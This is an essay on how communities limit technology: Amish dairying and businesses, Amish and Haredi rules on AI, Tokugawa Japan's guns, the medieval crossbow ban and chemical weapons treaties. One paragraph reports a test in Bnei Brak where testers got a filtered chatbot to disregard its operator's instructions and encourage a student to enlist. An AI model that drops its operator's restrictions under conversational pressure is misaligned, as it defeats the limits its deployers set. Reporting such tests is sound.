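Dairy farming put the churches under direct economic pressure. Amish farmers used to store their milk in cans in cool water, but buyers and regulators increasingly wanted refrigerated bulk tanks with agitators to keep the milk moving. In 1977, for instance, Indiana began requiring farmers to cool fresh milk to 50 degrees Fahrenheit within two hours. Farmers who still use cans can usually sell their milk only as grade B, which goes into cheese and sells for less.

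The Lancaster Amish began using bulk tanks in the late 1960s, according to Amish America's *Amish Milk Cans (Old-Fashioned)*. According to Amish America's *The Amish Dairy*, Amish farmers run their tanks from batteries or generators instead of the mains, and in Lancaster the milk truck comes on any day but Sunday. This let the dairies cool their milk while the churches kept their ban on mains electricity and their day of rest.

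Churches that refused the tanks found fewer and fewer buyers. By 1993 the creamery in Granger, Minnesota, was one of only two in the state that still took milk in cans (Steil, 1993, *Vanishing creameries in rural Minnesota noted*). Amish America's *Morning Milk* reports that, more recently, about a dozen Amish farmers around Monroe, Wisconsin, lost their buyer, and a co-operative turned them away because it did not take grade B milk. One group of Swartzentruber Amish in New York compromised by taking their cans by wagon to a milk co-operative's holding tank away from the farms. The bishop approved of this as a "step backwards", since trucks no longer had to drive into the settlement's farmyards.

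Allowing the tanks did not save every dairy, and some Lancaster farmers quit dairying when milk prices fell. One of them, Levi Stoltzfus Jr., auctioned all 66 of his cows at age 28, after three years in the business, according to Amish America's *Will Low Milk Prices Force Amish Out Of Dairying?*.

The move out of farming has been a much bigger change than the tanks. In 1965, 71 per cent of Amish men in the Holmes County settlement were farmers or farm labourers. By 2025, only 11.4 per cent of household heads who gave an occupation worked in agriculture, and carpentry and construction had become the most common work. Lancaster still had about 41 per cent in farming. Land is a large part of the reason. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, but a wage worker needs only two to four to graze his horses, so wage work lets far more families stay near their relatives.

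Many Amish people had considered the family farm essential to their way of life, and scholars worried about what would happen without it. In Lancaster, Ericksen (1980) found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave the church as the children of farmers. Greksa and Korbin found no such increase in Geauga, where about 15 per cent of farming families had at least one child leave the church, compared with 13 per cent of families where the father worked in a factory or lumber yard. In most of these settlements, the Amish stopped farming for a living but kept their church.

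Shops put new pressure on these limits, because their owners have to satisfy outside customers. Amos and his partners had no proper inventory system in their large shop selling clothes, fabrics and souvenirs, and they lost $200,000 by underpricing their goods. Amos suggested a computerised system and was surprised to find his partners relieved. They installed one with the internet disabled, though he wasn't sure that it was the right religious choice. Other owners get outsiders to do their online banking or build their websites. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) describes a 68-year-old cabinetmaker who runs a computer-guided saw.

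A computer built for these customers shows how hard it is to accept a technology only in part. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, has sold a stripped-down business computer since about 2004. It does word processing, spreadsheets, accounts and design drawings. It has no internet connection, music or games, and every unit is the same so that nobody can add a program. Hoover had noticed that children find ways to use ordinary computers that their parents don't know about. He guesses he sells about 400 a year.

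People queued at Hoover's first trade show. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, he says he never asked the church for permission, which he thinks was probably a mistake. Some Plain communities (the Amish and similar Mennonite groups) banned his machine because it was too close to an ordinary computer. More often, he says, communities adopted it, grew dissatisfied because he wouldn't let them add programs, made their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". He may overstate the drift, since he is describing his competitors. But he makes no great claims for his own side either, and expects the Lancaster Amish to have "a big split" over smartphones.

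### What the limits cost

The limits cost Amish people some income. A farmer who sells his milk in cans accepts a lower price for it, and a shopkeeper without a computer may not notice that he is losing money. Bishops also limit the size of companies, so Amish shops tend to have ten or fewer workers, and when a business outgrows the limit, the bishops often make the owner sell it, according to MIT Technology Review. The sale can benefit the owner, according to the magazine, because he avoids the troubles of a middle-sized company, but he doesn't get to choose whether to sell.

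Amish schooling ends after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, which rules out most professions for children before they are old enough to decide for themselves. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court held that Wisconsin would violate Amish parents' freedom of religion by forcing them to send their children to school beyond that point. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had weighed the parents' wishes without asking what the children wanted, although their future was at stake.

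Limited schooling probably also helps the churches keep their members, by making it harder to take up another way of life. Hickey points out that nobody can measure the effect, because there is no comparison group of Amish people with a high-school education. If the effect is large, some of the retention that makes Amish limits look successful harms people who would have preferred to leave.

Ems, who admires much of what she saw, also mentions limited medicine and strictly enforced gender roles, and describes shunning as potentially devastating. Families can find it hard to carry out. A woman named Lena told WORLD's *Plain truth* that she couldn't abide by her church's strict shunning, so she let Moses visit but made him hide his car. Even those who leave before baptism feel drawn back home. When a young person moves out of a Swartzentruber household during Rumspringa, the family keeps setting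 a place for them at every meal, according to The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return*. Anderson finds that people who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities, which suggests that many of them want different rules more than they want to leave Amish life behind.

### Refusing technology inside a society that uses it

The technology writer Kevin Kelly admired the Amish as ingenious tinkerers who choose their tools with care, but he argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that the wider technological society makes their restraint possible. The Amish do not mine the metal in their mowers, refine their own kerosene, make their own solar panels or train their own doctors. The objection is sound as far as it goes. A furniture workshop with a diesel generator depends on other people to build diesel engines, and the Amish can watch how a device affects other people only after those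 people buy it. If everyone had adopted Amish rules in 1910, Amish carpenters would have no cordless drills to consider.

The Amish also depend on outsiders for protection, because a community that refuses to use force can keep its own rules only while people who do use force leave it alone. Other Americans defend the country they live in, and courts and legislatures protect their way of life. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service in a draft, from school attendance to the age of sixteen, and from Social Security. Their forebears had no such protection. Adult baptism was a capital offence in sixteenth-century Europe, and the authorities there tortured and killed thousands of Anabaptists. Many of their descendants later settled in Pennsylvania because its founder, William Penn, welcomed them.

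This makes the competitive pressure on an Amish church much milder than the pressure on a state that gives up a weapon. A neighbour with a tractor may undersell an Amish farmer or outbid him for land, but can't use the tractor to govern him. The farmer loses income by falling behind, whereas a state that falls behind an armed rival may lose its independence.

The Amish have coped with competitive pressure for a century. They sell milk and furniture in the same markets as everyone else, and many of their businesses thrive without a company car or grid electricity. They make up some of the disadvantage with family labour, cheap loans and specialised trades. Their exemption from Social Security also helps, because it spares them a tax that their competitors pay. Their record is good evidence that competition doesn't force every group to adopt every profitable tool.

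The survival of Amish limits only partly answers the worry that competition wears limits down. Amish churches relaxed their rules most where refusing a technology threatened people's livelihoods, as with milk tanks, shop machinery and business phones. They kept their bans on television and on mains electricity in the home, which make life less convenient and pleasant but rarely lose anyone a customer. The ban on owning cars is the best counterexample, because it costs builders and shopkeepers money every week, though even here the churches let them hire a driver.

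## How have communities that limit technology responded to AI?

Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, is entering Amish life through business, as the mobile phone did. Erik German reported on this from Holmes County, Ohio, in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, 2026). He visited Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister and business owner whose wife had caught him using a chatbot to write her Valentine. Wengerd has helped make decisions about technology for his congregation, which bars smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and internet access through a religious filter.

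Other members of the Wengerd family use chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, a cousin who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company, started testing them soon after they came out. If he had only a fax machine and voicemail, he told German, "I'd have to shut my doors." Another cousin, 19-year-old John Wengerd, likes that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because he has internet access only at work. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that he rides a horse or feeds chickens when he goes home.

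Few Amish people seem to have gone this far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, guesses that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those who do have tried generative AI. Together, these estimates imply fewer than 5 per cent of the settlement, or under 2,000 of its roughly 40,000 people. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* makes a similar calculation but notes that it may miss young people, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their parents. The most enthusiastic users German describes come from what he calls "one clan of early adopters", so his title probably exaggerates the trend.

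### AI over an ordinary phone line

Lewis Wengerd, 21, used AI without the internet. His employer, a concrete contractor, had asked him to research an excavating machine. He had no computer to hand and his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone and asked the chatbot his questions.

Churches that ban smartphones but permit flip phones rely on the handset to limit what members can do. This works for cameras and web browsers, which a simple phone can leave out. But ChatGPT runs in distant data centres, and members can reach it by voice from any telephone. A church may therefore approve a phone and find years later that it can do something the church never considered. The wireless home phones that some districts adopted to keep out texting and mobile data could also call ChatGPT. Allen Hoover's offline computers keep AI out because they have no network connection,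 but a telephone needs one to work.

A church could make a rule about AI itself. In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, published in Front Porch Republic, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane, writing as an outsider to the Amish, argues that AI products now appear too quickly for any community to weigh them one at a time. She suggests deciding about the whole category first and the exceptions afterwards, as the Amish rejected car ownership and then worked out when to accept a lift. In principle, such a rule would cover calling a chatbot from a flip phone, but it would be hard to enforce because the call looks like any other, unless the phone is shared and other people are listening.

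According to Amish America, the Amish still have to work out whether and how to use AI, as with earlier technologies. Being undecided at this stage is normal for the Amish, but some strictly Orthodox Jewish leaders have ruled on AI much faster.

### How kosher phones work

Strictly Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, also try to keep outside influences away from their families. Many belong to Hasidic groups, each led by a rebbe. In May 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled the New York Mets' baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. In Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the anthropologist Ayala Fader says the rabbis originally wanted a total ban but soon realised they couldn't have one, and accepted filtering as a compromise. An industry grew up to sell "kosher" devices, which either filter the internet or have no browser.

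Families use rabbinical approval to decide which phone to buy. In Israel, according to Israel National News, a rabbis' committee also runs a telephone authority that blocks unsuitable numbers, so it can control which numbers an approved phone can call as well as what the phone contains. Specialist organisations install filters on phones and computers that people need for work.

Schools give families a strong reason to comply. In 2015 the schools of the Skver Hasidim, based in New Square, New York, made parents accept rules or risk their children's expulsion. One rule banned mobile phones without web filters, according to Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). Employers have applied similar pressure. A rebbe of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, once told its institutions to start removing administrators, ritual slaughterers and scribes who kept smartphones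 after a four-week grace period, Israel National News reported. Amish shunning mostly threatens people who leave, whereas these penalties affect people who intend to stay.

The system depends on telling safe phones from unsafe ones. Around the start of 2026, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, discovered that people could reach AI services by calling a number from a phone without internet access. The United States has no equivalent of the Israeli committee, so nobody could block the numbers for them.

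### What the rabbis have ruled

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the 16 members of Skver's rabbinical court prohibited AI "in every way and form, even via phone", calling it an open internet without a filter. Within weeks, Satmar leaders and the rebbes of two Bobov groups had also issued warnings, according to Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*.

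On 4 January 2026, the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and the heads of more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood. They called for a communal fast, told schools to eliminate the use of open AI, especially by calling or texting, and agreed to promote phones and phone lines that block it, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. A second meeting followed later that week, but the leaders had still not set a date for the fast, according to The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*.

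The Gur Hasidim issued the most precise rule in February 2026. Their rabbis banned any "dialogue" with an AI system on any device, even for earning a living, and the use of AI customer service. Members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if the group's supervisory centre approves, Israel National News reported. This is close to the kind of rule Lane recommends, because it bans a kind of use, whatever the device, and so covers a flip phone as well as a laptop. It is also stricter than anything German describes among the Amish, who use chatbots mainly for work.

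In late May, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of Satmar's two branches, gave an emergency address to its institutions around the world. He said that families could keep earlier dangers such as computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, but "This time there is no such solution." He told followers to avoid any device that gives access to AI, including kosher phones, and to report anyone they knew was using it to that person's school or institution, according to Israel National News. Reporting takes the place of inspecting phones, since looking at a handset no longer reveals much about whether its owner uses AI.

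The compromise of 2012 was designed to keep out bad content, but some of the rabbis' objections would remain even if the filters worked perfectly. Haredi men may study Torah, the body of Jewish scripture and teaching, well into adulthood, and the Lakewood rabbis value the effort of that study for its own sake. One leader told Keene that he wanted people to open the book and find their own question and answer, rather than get a talk for the Sabbath meal at the push of a button. Another worry was that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will cope badly with friction at home.

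### How far people follow the rulings

No Haredi authority can bind all the others. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that some Haredim mocked the Lakewood meeting or argued that AI has kosher uses. Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness doesn't matter if nobody follows his rule.

The available evidence suggests that many ultra-Orthodox Jews use AI despite the bans on it. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 per cent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two-thirds asked it questions about Jewish law. These figures come from NEWSru.co.il's *Hasidic communities in the US debate the use of AI* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times of Israel report. An informal survey may well over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, so 94 per cent is probably too high for ultra-Orthodox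 Jews as a whole. Even a much lower figure would mean that use was common two years after the first bans.

*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes a test of a heavily filtered public computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel. A filter can block a forbidden website, but a chatbot discusses every subject through the same page, so the filtering company inserts instructions telling the AI what to avoid. Within a few minutes of conversation, Spiriton's team got the chatbot to disregard these instructions. When they posed as a religious student with doubts about avoiding military service, it encouraged him to enlist.

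Haredi limits, like Amish ones, are weakest where they threaten someone's living. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Haredi community, told Spiriton that several friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work. He also said that "everyone" around him consults ChatGPT, though that is only his impression. Even Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who vehemently opposes AI, says that two of his daughters use it in their jobs in graphic design and accounting. Keene's sources similarly expect AI to become unavoidable in online commerce, on which many Haredi households in America now depend.

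Chuta fears that people will stop consulting their rabbi and choose whichever of a chatbot's answers is easiest. A young woman whom Spiriton calls Malki, who left an insular Hasidic community at about 20, describes turning to AI as a rescue. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, and she did not contact the organisations that help people leave because they frightened her. She used AI to think through work, relationships and how to tell her parents. The rabbis were right that a chatbot could weaken their hold on members, but the limits they wanted would have left Malki more alone.

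Some religious bodies have decided to use AI on their own terms. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel built Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature, at the suggestion of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach. He says it should not replace a living rabbi. In The Yeshiva World's *Ask It Anything*, the Jewish group Guard Your Eyes advertises an AI hotline that takes questions about sexual purity from any phone. In the Hebrew report *The AI revolution reaches the rabbinical courts*, Levi (2026) writes that Israel's state rabbinical courts, which handle Jewish marriage and divorce, plan to use AI to record and document their hearings. The Mennonite Central Committee, an Anabaptist relief agency, uses AI in some of its work. Garber, who sat on the committee that drafted the agency's AI policy, explains in *Five things Friday roundup* that it permits AI only where it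 fits the organisation's values.

### Refusing AI and stopping it

The Amish and Haredim have tried to limit their own use of AI but not to prevent its development. The Skver, Lakewood, Gur and Satmar rulings are instructions to followers and their institutions, not demands that companies stop building AI. The communities have almost no leverage over those companies. They don't supply the chips or the researchers, and if every Amish person in North America stopped using chatbots, AI companies would lose very few customers.

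Communities can refuse AI, at least in part. By Yoder's estimates, more than 95 per cent of the Amish in Holmes County have never tried generative AI, though many of them have had no occasion to. Those who use it at work can still keep it out of the bedroom. The Israeli committee can block a phone number once it learns of the number. Avoiding AI completely looks much harder for any group whose members need computers to earn a living, and the Haredi bans have fallen far short of that.

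Continued development elsewhere also makes AI harder to refuse. In Williamsburg, Brooklyn, a customer asked Baruch Kahana to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. Kahana has spent ten years making devices kosher for the Technology Awareness Group but had never had such a request, and the group's founder admits that it can't yet control these services effectively. Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, is developing a conversational phone system so that people with kosher phones can check symptoms and book appointments, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO SMARTPHONE NEEDED*. If the system runs on AI, a Gur Hasid who obeys his rabbis will have to book another way. People who refuse AI increasingly depend on others to keep offering phones and apps without it, or a human receptionist, whereas an Amish farmer could do without a car by not buying one.

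## Did Tokugawa Japan really give up the gun?

The Amish and the Haredim limit their own use of technologies that the people around them still make and buy. Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a whole country that mastered a powerful weapon and then supposedly went back to an older one. The example comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin had been a soldier in the Korean War, and he hoped Japan's experience would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons, according to a page in the Nippon Foundation's online library. Historians of Japan reject his central claim, but a smaller one holds up despite their criticism.

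### The story as Perrin told it

By the traditional account, guns reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese travellers landed on the island of Tanegashima with matchlocks, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. The island's lord bought them, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, so demand was high. *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of Perrin's book, reports that one army fielded 10,000 gunners at a battle in 1575, and that about twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that Japan had probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its guns.

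The figure of 10,000 is probably too high, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), but the growth was real. The Date family, lords of Sendai, had 100 gunners in their army for Korea in 1592 and 1,200 in the Sekigahara campaign eight years later.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won that campaign and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. In Perrin's account, guns then declined mainly because the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, hated them. A peasant who had quickly learned to use a matchlock could kill a samurai who had trained for years with sword, spear and bow. The shoguns therefore turned gun-making into a state monopoly and allowed very little of it. Perrin thought that after a rebellion in 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years, until American warships forced the country open.

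The monopoly did exist. In 1607 the government made Nagahama, near Kyoto, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, and gunsmiths there had to report to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, before selling any. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they wouldn't need to sell in secret. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy that draws on Perrin, gives the government's standing order in 1673 as 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García treats the same numbers as totals for 1625 to 1673. The yearly reading seems more likely, since 44 families of gunsmiths were living in the town around 1625, but even that was few guns for a warrior class of roughly a million people.

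### Guns in the villages

Perrin's claim that Japan became almost gun-free is the weakest part of his book. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, presents the evidence Japanese historians have gathered against it since the 1980s. In 1687, peasants in Matsumoto, a domain ruled by a lord, had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's samurai had 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south-west, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. A common estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns nationwide is based on the size of the samurai population, so it may well be too low.

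The American historian David Howell, whose work Lauro (2012) uses in *Displaying Authority*, explains that villagers had so many guns because peasants used them as farm tools to keep boar and deer off the crops. Howell describes guns as having "social lives" because their purpose and meaning depended on who held them and when.

The Tokugawa shoguns inherited a 1588 order from Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified most of Japan, to confiscate peasants' swords, bows, spears and guns. But a later article of the order mentioned only swords, and Enomoto argues that the order's main purpose was to distinguish samurai from everyone else. Officials seem to have made no concerted effort to collect guns. After the rising of 1637–38, in which some 14,000 peasants fought their lords, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels in his area. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent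 the revolt, and in 1639 his successor even returned the guns to the rebels.

The shogunate never banned guns outright but required licences, first in the region around Edo and then, from the 1680s, across the country. A villager could have a gun for hunting, scaring animals away from crops or, rarely, self-defence. Villages ran the system from day to day. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted more.

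Officials did enforce the licensing, which Enomoto's account rather underplays. Galindo García gives the results of gun surveys in several domains, and in three of them inspectors confiscated about as many guns as they left in use, though the villages still had thousands afterwards. They took 500 and left 540 in Matsumoto, took 3,080 and left 2,780 in Owari, and took 8,013 and left 6,994 in Kishū.

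### Guns among the samurai

The samurai did not despise guns either. The well-known remark that the Japanese thought guns were "for cowards alone" comes from Cosme de Torres, a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1570, a generation before the Tokugawa came to power. Under the Tokugawa, marksmanship became a respectable martial art. Eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on it between 1608 and 1621. Ieyasu was known as a superb shot, and in 1620 his son added a ceremonial volley to the New Year celebrations.

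Lords kept arsenals because the shogun expected them to. In 1633 the lord of Mibu, a small domain, had to keep 80 guns ready to hand over if war came. The shogun also kept adding to his own armouries. Lauro describes guns in wedding processions, funerals and the parades in which lords travelled to Edo. In the 1820s a Dutch trader in Nagasaki watched a governor set out on a hunt with so many guns that the trader wondered if it was a military exercise.

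### What did decline

Gunmaking in the official centres did decline, though later than Perrin thought. Gunsmiths in Sakai, the other major centre, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Output was still rising half a century after the supposed turn away from guns, largely because the new licences gave farmers and hunters a legal reason to buy them. It then fell steeply, to either about 500 guns or fewer than 50 around 1700, since Galindo García gives both figures. Some of the business went to local gunsmiths and some to secret makers and sellers of unregistered guns, so the decline in the official centres overstates the decline in the country as a whole.

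Innovation in firearms nearly stopped. Japanese armies used much the same matchlock from the 1540s to the 1860s, as Romanchev (2024) notes in *Guns for the Samurai*. The Japanese knew about the flintlock, which makes its own spark, from 1643 but never adopted it. This was partly a sensible preference, because the blow of the flint disturbs the shooter's aim and flintlocks often misfire. European armies could tolerate these faults because they fired in massed volleys, but Japanese gunners prized individual marksmanship.

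The largest change was in how people used guns. After 1638 Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries, and villagers hardly ever used their guns as weapons. A decree of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also tacitly agreed not to shoot at each other. Peasants sometimes took guns to protests, but fired them as signals.

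So Japan did not abandon the gun. What it largely gave up was fighting with guns and improving them.

Historians disagree about whether even this was a choice. In the blog post, lupusyonderboy quotes Conrad Totman's view that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge's that peace made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making. The timing somewhat favours Astroth, because production did not fall when the fighting stopped, and its two sharpest drops followed the licensing rules of 1657 and their extension to the whole country. But those rules mostly shrank the market for farm guns, so the drops are weak evidence of how many weapons the lords would have bought.

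Peace alone doesn't explain the decline, and Japan is still of some use as an example of restraint, because some lords had reason to want better guns even in peacetime. They had fought against the Tokugawa and were never entirely loyal, and better arms would have improved their chances of overthrowing them. The shogunate clearly thought so too, since its guards searched travellers on the roads to Edo for smuggled guns. However, a stronger power imposed the limit on these lords. Only the shogunate chose restraint freely, since it could have developed better guns and didn't bother.

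### Why it could last so long

When the book came out, Watt doubted in a review that events in a feudal society, at peace and closed to the outside world, could prove that people can control technology in general. Those circumstances do explain a good deal of what happened in Japan.

Japan had one government that could enforce its rules. Lords had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages, and the cost of travelling in style left them less money for armies. In the earlier example of two rivals, each side holds back only if it trusts the other. A Tokugawa lord didn't need to trust his neighbour, because the shogun was watching both of them. One house had already beaten the others, which lupusyonderboy leaves out when suggesting that disarming Japan's warring houses was almost like disarming the world's great powers.

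Japan also faced no immediate foreign threat. Its invasions of Korea had failed, but nobody invaded Japan in return, so falling behind in weapons had no obvious downside.

The ruling class had its own reasons to like the arrangement. Perrin put too much weight on the samurai's love of swords, but they did gain from being the only people allowed to carry weapons for fighting. Lords who might have resisted limits on their own arsenals were happy to see commoners lose guns.

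Finally, the shogunate controlled foreign trade. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to a small island in Nagasaki harbour, so a lord who couldn't get guns from Nagahama couldn't easily buy them abroad.

Luck also helped, because infantry firearms changed little anywhere between the sixteenth century and the early nineteenth, as Romanchev points out. A country whose small arms stopped improving in 1640 therefore did not have hopelessly outdated ones in 1800. The rifles that made the old muskets obsolete spread through the world's armies only between the 1840s and the 1860s, just as Western ships were arriving in Japanese waters.

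### How fast Japan rearmed

Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed some Japanese, including Takashima Shūhan, a wealthy official in Nagasaki, who bought muskets and cannon through the Dutch and trained about 300 men in Western drill. In 1841 he demonstrated the weapons and drill near Edo to the shogun's officials, who were impressed enough to buy his weapons. The next year, however, the authorities convicted him of acting without permission and locked him up.

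In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate pardoned Takashima and made him its chief instructor in gunnery. In 1855 it planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets, and by 1861 its contractors had produced 8,000, according to Hoya, in *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Tokyo. These muskets were already out of date. Foreign dealers had found that they could sell Japan muskets nobody else wanted, and in 1855 a shipment of 10,000 flintlocks from one American ship sold there for five dollars each.

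Real rearmament came in the 1860s. In 1865 the domain of Satsuma held a contest between a master of the matchlock and an 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle. At 200 yards the master and his best pupils mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks on the metal target. The boy's bullets went halfway through it. By Romanchev's figures, Japan imported between 517,000 and 607,000 small arms from 1863 to 1869, depending on how one fills the gaps in the port records. In 1867 alone it imported about 168,000, nearly as many as the whole traditional stock of matchlocks. According to *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess 2020), this demand overshadowed every other kind of foreign trade.

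Hardly any of these guns were used to fight foreigners. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country by itself, so it had to let the lords arm themselves, and its control over imports broke down. The old rivalry it had suppressed since 1615 resumed, now with modern rifles. When the shogunate attacked the rebellious domain of Chōshū in 1866, a samurai observer noted that the Chōshū troops fired from cover with new breech-loaders and had not brought a single spear. The shogunate lost that war and fell in 1868.

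Gun imports peaked about fifteen years after Perry's arrival. The limits on guns had lasted more than two centuries because the shogunate could stop the lords from arming and had no foreign enemy to arm against. Once it needed guns against foreigners, it could no longer keep them from the lords.

### The ban on the crossbow

Medieval Europe tried a similar limit without a government strong enough to enforce it. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Catholic Church, forbade using crossbowmen and archers against Christians. It called their art "hateful to God" and threatened offenders with excommunication. Europe's knights had much the same grievance as Perrin's samurai, because a commoner with a few weeks' practice could put a bolt through expensive armour.

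The ban on crossbows had little effect. Richard I of England used crossbowmen freely and died of a crossbow wound in France in 1199. In 1215 the English barons made King John promise to send his foreign crossbowmen home, but they objected to his use of mercenaries, not to the weapon. The French king hired Genoese crossbowmen to fight the English at Crécy in 1346.

A pope could excommunicate a king, but he could not inspect the king's armoury, close his workshops or protect him from a neighbour who ignored the ban and kept using crossbows. The council had also left crossbows lawful against non-Christians, so workshops had good reason to keep making them and soldiers to keep practising. Knights resented the weapon, but their resentment was not enough to make the ban work. This suggests that in Japan, too, the shogun's power over the lords mattered more than the pride of the samurai.

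## Why did states renounce chemical and biological weapons, and how well has it held?

Governments first banned poison gas before any army had used it on a large scale. At The Hague in 1899, France, Germany, Russia and other states agreed not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials could argue that this didn't break the agreement, because the cylinders weren't projectiles. The British released chlorine at Loos that September.

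The armies later added phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, and mustard gas, which blisters the skin and can linger on the ground for days. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million. Gas did not decide the war, partly because masks improved almost as fast as the gases. About 3 per cent of British gas casualties died, a far smaller share than of men hit by bullets and shells.

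In 1925 governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a protocol that banned using poison gas or germs in war, but not making or stockpiling them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others also attached reservations under which the protocol bound them only towards other members, and only until an enemy broke it. It therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and the major powers kept stocks in case somebody did.

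This promise gave little protection to countries that could not retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

### Why armies in Europe held back in the Second World War

Britain had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians by the time war broke out in 1939, but apart from a few isolated incidents, no army used gas on the European battlefield.

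Fear of retaliation best explains why states held back. The main European powers all had gas and aircraft that could drop it on cities. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against Soviet troops, Britain would use it against Germany on the largest possible scale. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if an enemy did so first. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that the same holds for arms control in general, and that in the heat of war armies hold back because they fear reprisals, not because other countries would disapprove.

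Germany held back from using nerve agents partly because it wrongly feared that the Allies had them too. German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, which were much deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. But in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents as well.

Britain and Germany also held back partly because they were unready for gas warfare at the times they might have started it. Britain was most tempted in 1940, when its generals planned to spray gas on any German troops who landed on British beaches, but it had little gas. Germany had large stocks of tabun by 1944, but it had lost control of the air, and its cities would have suffered far more than London in an exchange. Its army also depended on hundreds of thousands of horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

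The limited usefulness of gas is a weaker explanation. An army that is advancing quickly doesn't want to contaminate the ground ahead of it, which helps explain why Germany didn't use gas in 1940 and the Allies didn't use it in 1944. But it can't explain why the Germans didn't use gas on the crowded beaches of Normandy. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops there, thought afterwards that they could have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if the Germans had used even a little gas.

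Moral revulsion didn't restrain Hitler, whose regime was murdering people with gas in extermination camps. Nor did it stop Britain from planning to use gas in 1940. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using gas without regard to morality, and they advised against it on military grounds. The best evidence for a taboo comes from the Pacific, where the United States did not use gas even though by 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated in kind. Roosevelt's dislike of gas seems to have been sincere. Many officers shared it, and armies that disliked gas prepared less to use it, which may be the main way the taboo mattered.

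### Declare, inspect, destroy

Iraq showed what could happen when only one side had gas. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but in the 1980s it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. By then the major powers had more to fear from other countries' gas than to gain from their own ageing stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said the United States would not use gas even in retaliation once a global treaty took effect.

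The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It bans making, owning, and using chemical weapons, and it permits no reservations to these bans. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out for 193 member states.

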